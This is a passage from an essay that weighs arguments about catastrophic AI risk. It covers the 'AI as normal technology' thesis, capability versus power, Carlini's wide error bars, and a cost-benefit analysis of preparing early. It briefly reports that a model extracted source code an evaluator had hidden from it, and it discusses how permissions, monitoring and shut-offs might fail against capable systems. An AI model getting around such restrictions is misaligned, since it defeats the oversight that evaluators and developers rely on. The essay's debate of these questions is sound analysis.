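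Some sceptics reject step 1 of the argument. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that it is many key innovations away. The speed of recent progress is a reason to doubt his confidence, but even if he is wrong, the other five steps still need support.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. Their view does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model more sympathetic to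 it.

**Capability** is what a system can do, while **power** is the ability to change the world around it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a chess game in which even an unpractised player can beat a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns.

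But the chess example assumes that the machine can't get more pieces. In practice, people give agents passwords, budgets and control of software because this access makes the agents more useful. So capability gives people a reason to hand over power, though it does not bring power automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should limit how much power they hand over.

They also think people can control AI without alignment, which means giving a system goals that match what people want. They don't consider this particularly hard and would rely on familiar engineering methods, such as restricting a system's permissions, monitoring it and adding automatic shut-offs. These methods would help against any of the dangers above. However, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted source code that METR had hidden from it. Engineers can fix a flaw once they know about it, but a more capable system is more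 likely to find one they missed.

Their economic argument is that **adoption is slow**. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by AI standards, but some delays have little to do with AI. Narayanan points out that a new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials.

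Poor reliability is another reason for delay. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them, and only the first kind is safe to leave unsupervised. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Slow adoption by most people doesn't rule out danger from a few fast adopters. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adapt, but a handful of companies already use AI for research, and that could be enough for AI to speed up its own development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep following the pattern of past technologies.

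Narayanan partly accepts this. He expects people to remain necessary for the parts of research that are hard to specify, and thinks this helps them stay in control. But he says fully automated self-improvement could change this, and considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. This matters because METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the main obstacles are outside the laboratory.

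Narayanan also argues that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in a surprising number of tasks. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the exact weather a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster is. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. An AI system could likewise gain a lot of influence without predicting the future very well.

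### People using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should compare AI acting alone with people using AI. Our education and tools would make us seem superintelligent to someone from the ancient world, although our brains are no better. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, particularly if the trained people work in teams and have simple software.

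Scott Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim is not about biology. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can already get almost everything useful out of the available data, so extra computation won't help the way it does in chess.

Working with AI is an advantage only while the person adds something. The best chess engines are so far ahead of people that a champion who overruled one would usually choose a worse move, but Alpöge clearly helped Claude find the Riemann proof. As AI improves, people may add less to the work and mostly decide what it is for. Companies will also be tempted to remove people if waiting for their approval slows the work down.

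People can resist this by choosing which kind of AI to build. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes that developers train AI specifically to do research with people. Narayanan has a similar aim and admits that success isn't guaranteed. He also thinks that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, even if the systems were aligned. So he also worries about a gap, if people respond to it badly.

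### Machines that already exceed people

Another objection to the argument for catastrophe is that machines have exceeded humans in many narrow fields without causing any disaster. Chess engines, for example, have been rated above every human since 2006.

Chess engines are good evidence that superhuman skill is not dangerous in itself. But they only choose moves, so the steps in the argument about long-term goals and escaping control don't apply to them. People also remained better at nearly everything else, including deciding when to switch the engines off. A capability gap would be broad by definition, and no machine has ever had that kind of lead.

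Current agents are somewhere in between. They have drafted repairs for security holes in Linux, and someone who can find and repair such a hole can probably also exploit it. The safe record of chess engines is weak evidence that systems with these skills and internet access are safe.

### Carlini's case for wide error bars

Concern means that a possibility deserves attention and preparation now, even if it isn't the most likely outcome. A hospital, for example, buys a backup generator without predicting a power cut. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, but he knows of no decisive argument against it and thinks the possibility should strongly influence collective decisions.

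The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argues for very wide error bars on forecasts of AI progress. In March 2025 he wouldn't have been surprised if language models did most valuable mental work better than experts within three to five years. He also wouldn't have been surprised if, after five years, they had only become better and cheaper in ordinary ways. He expected something in between.

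Carlini thinks nobody has shown that language models have a hard limit. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon can't reach the moon, but no known law stops language models from improving. Models have repeatedly done things that people said they would never do. Carlini made this mistake himself, dismissing language models as toys until about 2021. He therefore asks sceptics to write down in advance what would change their minds.

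His example of how progress could stall is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years, then fourfold in the next four. In the 1960s it was reasonable to expect a moon base soon. Then the share halved within five years and never recovered, and no one has walked on the moon since 1972. Language models also improved partly because companies spent much more on them, and that growth in spending could end in the same way.

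An early plateau has become less likely since then. Carlini suggested that creating new knowledge might be the last barrier that models couldn't cross, but in 2026 they produced proofs that no human had found. AI companies still depend on investors, though, so the comparison with NASA still applies.

### What waiting costs

Suppose preparation takes five years and a capability gap is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2 to 20 years from now. If preparation starts now, it finishes in year 5, so the gap arrives before then in 3 of the 18 possible years, or 17% of cases. If the gap arrives before preparation has started, preparation begins then. The last column averages over all arrival dates.

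| When preparation starts | Chance that the gap arrives first | Average time unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 17% | 3 months |
| In 5 years | 44% | 18 months |
| 2 years before the gap, after a clear warning | 100% | 3 years |
| When the gap arrives | 100% | 5 years |

Waiting would do no harm if people could be sure of a clear warning five years ahead. But MIRI expects it to stay uncertain when superintelligence will arrive until it is imminent or already exists. Professional Go players had less than two years' warning before AI surpassed them.

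Starting now wastes the cost of preparation if no dangerous gap ever arrives. Let *p* be the chance that one does, *C* the cost of preparing and *L* the loss from each unprepared year. Compared with waiting for a two-year warning, starting now avoids 2.75 unprepared years if the gap comes and wastes *C* if it doesn't. It is therefore the better choice when:

*p* × 2.75*L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

| Loss from one unprepared year | Chance of a dangerous gap needed to justify starting now |
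|---|---|
| 10 times the cost of preparing | 3.5% |
| Equal to the cost of preparing | 27% |
| A tenth of the cost of preparing | 78% |

Cheap measures can therefore be worthwhile at a probability far too low to justify drastic ones. Testing models and collecting the data that Chan and colleagues propose cost fairly little and would be useful even if progress slowed. Halting AI development would mean giving up many benefits if the alarm was false. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Sinha (2026) adds in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern, which should also be counted in *C*.

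Some measures fall between these extremes. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that the option to slow down AI development later would be extremely valuable. Creating that option should require much less sacrifice than slowing down now.

Early preparation can also target the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. They prefer measures that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. Their point supports choosing flexible measures, but it is a weak reason to wait, because those measures also take time.

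### Small probabilities

The same calculation can lead to absurd results. If an unprepared year cost 10,000 times as much as preparing, a probability of 0.004% would justify starting now. If the calculation includes human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any measure. Anyone could then demand money by inventing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

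But concern about a capability gap doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Nobody knows how likely AGI is to lead to a dangerous gap, but if the chance were one in ten, for illustration, the overall chance of danger would be about 4%. For the overall chance to be as low as one in 100,000, AGI would have to lead to danger in only one case out of 40,000. Nobody understands the goals of future AI systems well enough to be confident that the risk is that low.

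Very large stakes can also count against drastic action. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might carry its own small risk of disaster, for example by giving enormous power to whoever enforced it. A tiny chance of catastrophe can't be enough to justify a ban if the ban might carry a similar chance. So the objection succeeds against anyone who puts the danger at one in a million and still demands a ban because the stakes are so high.
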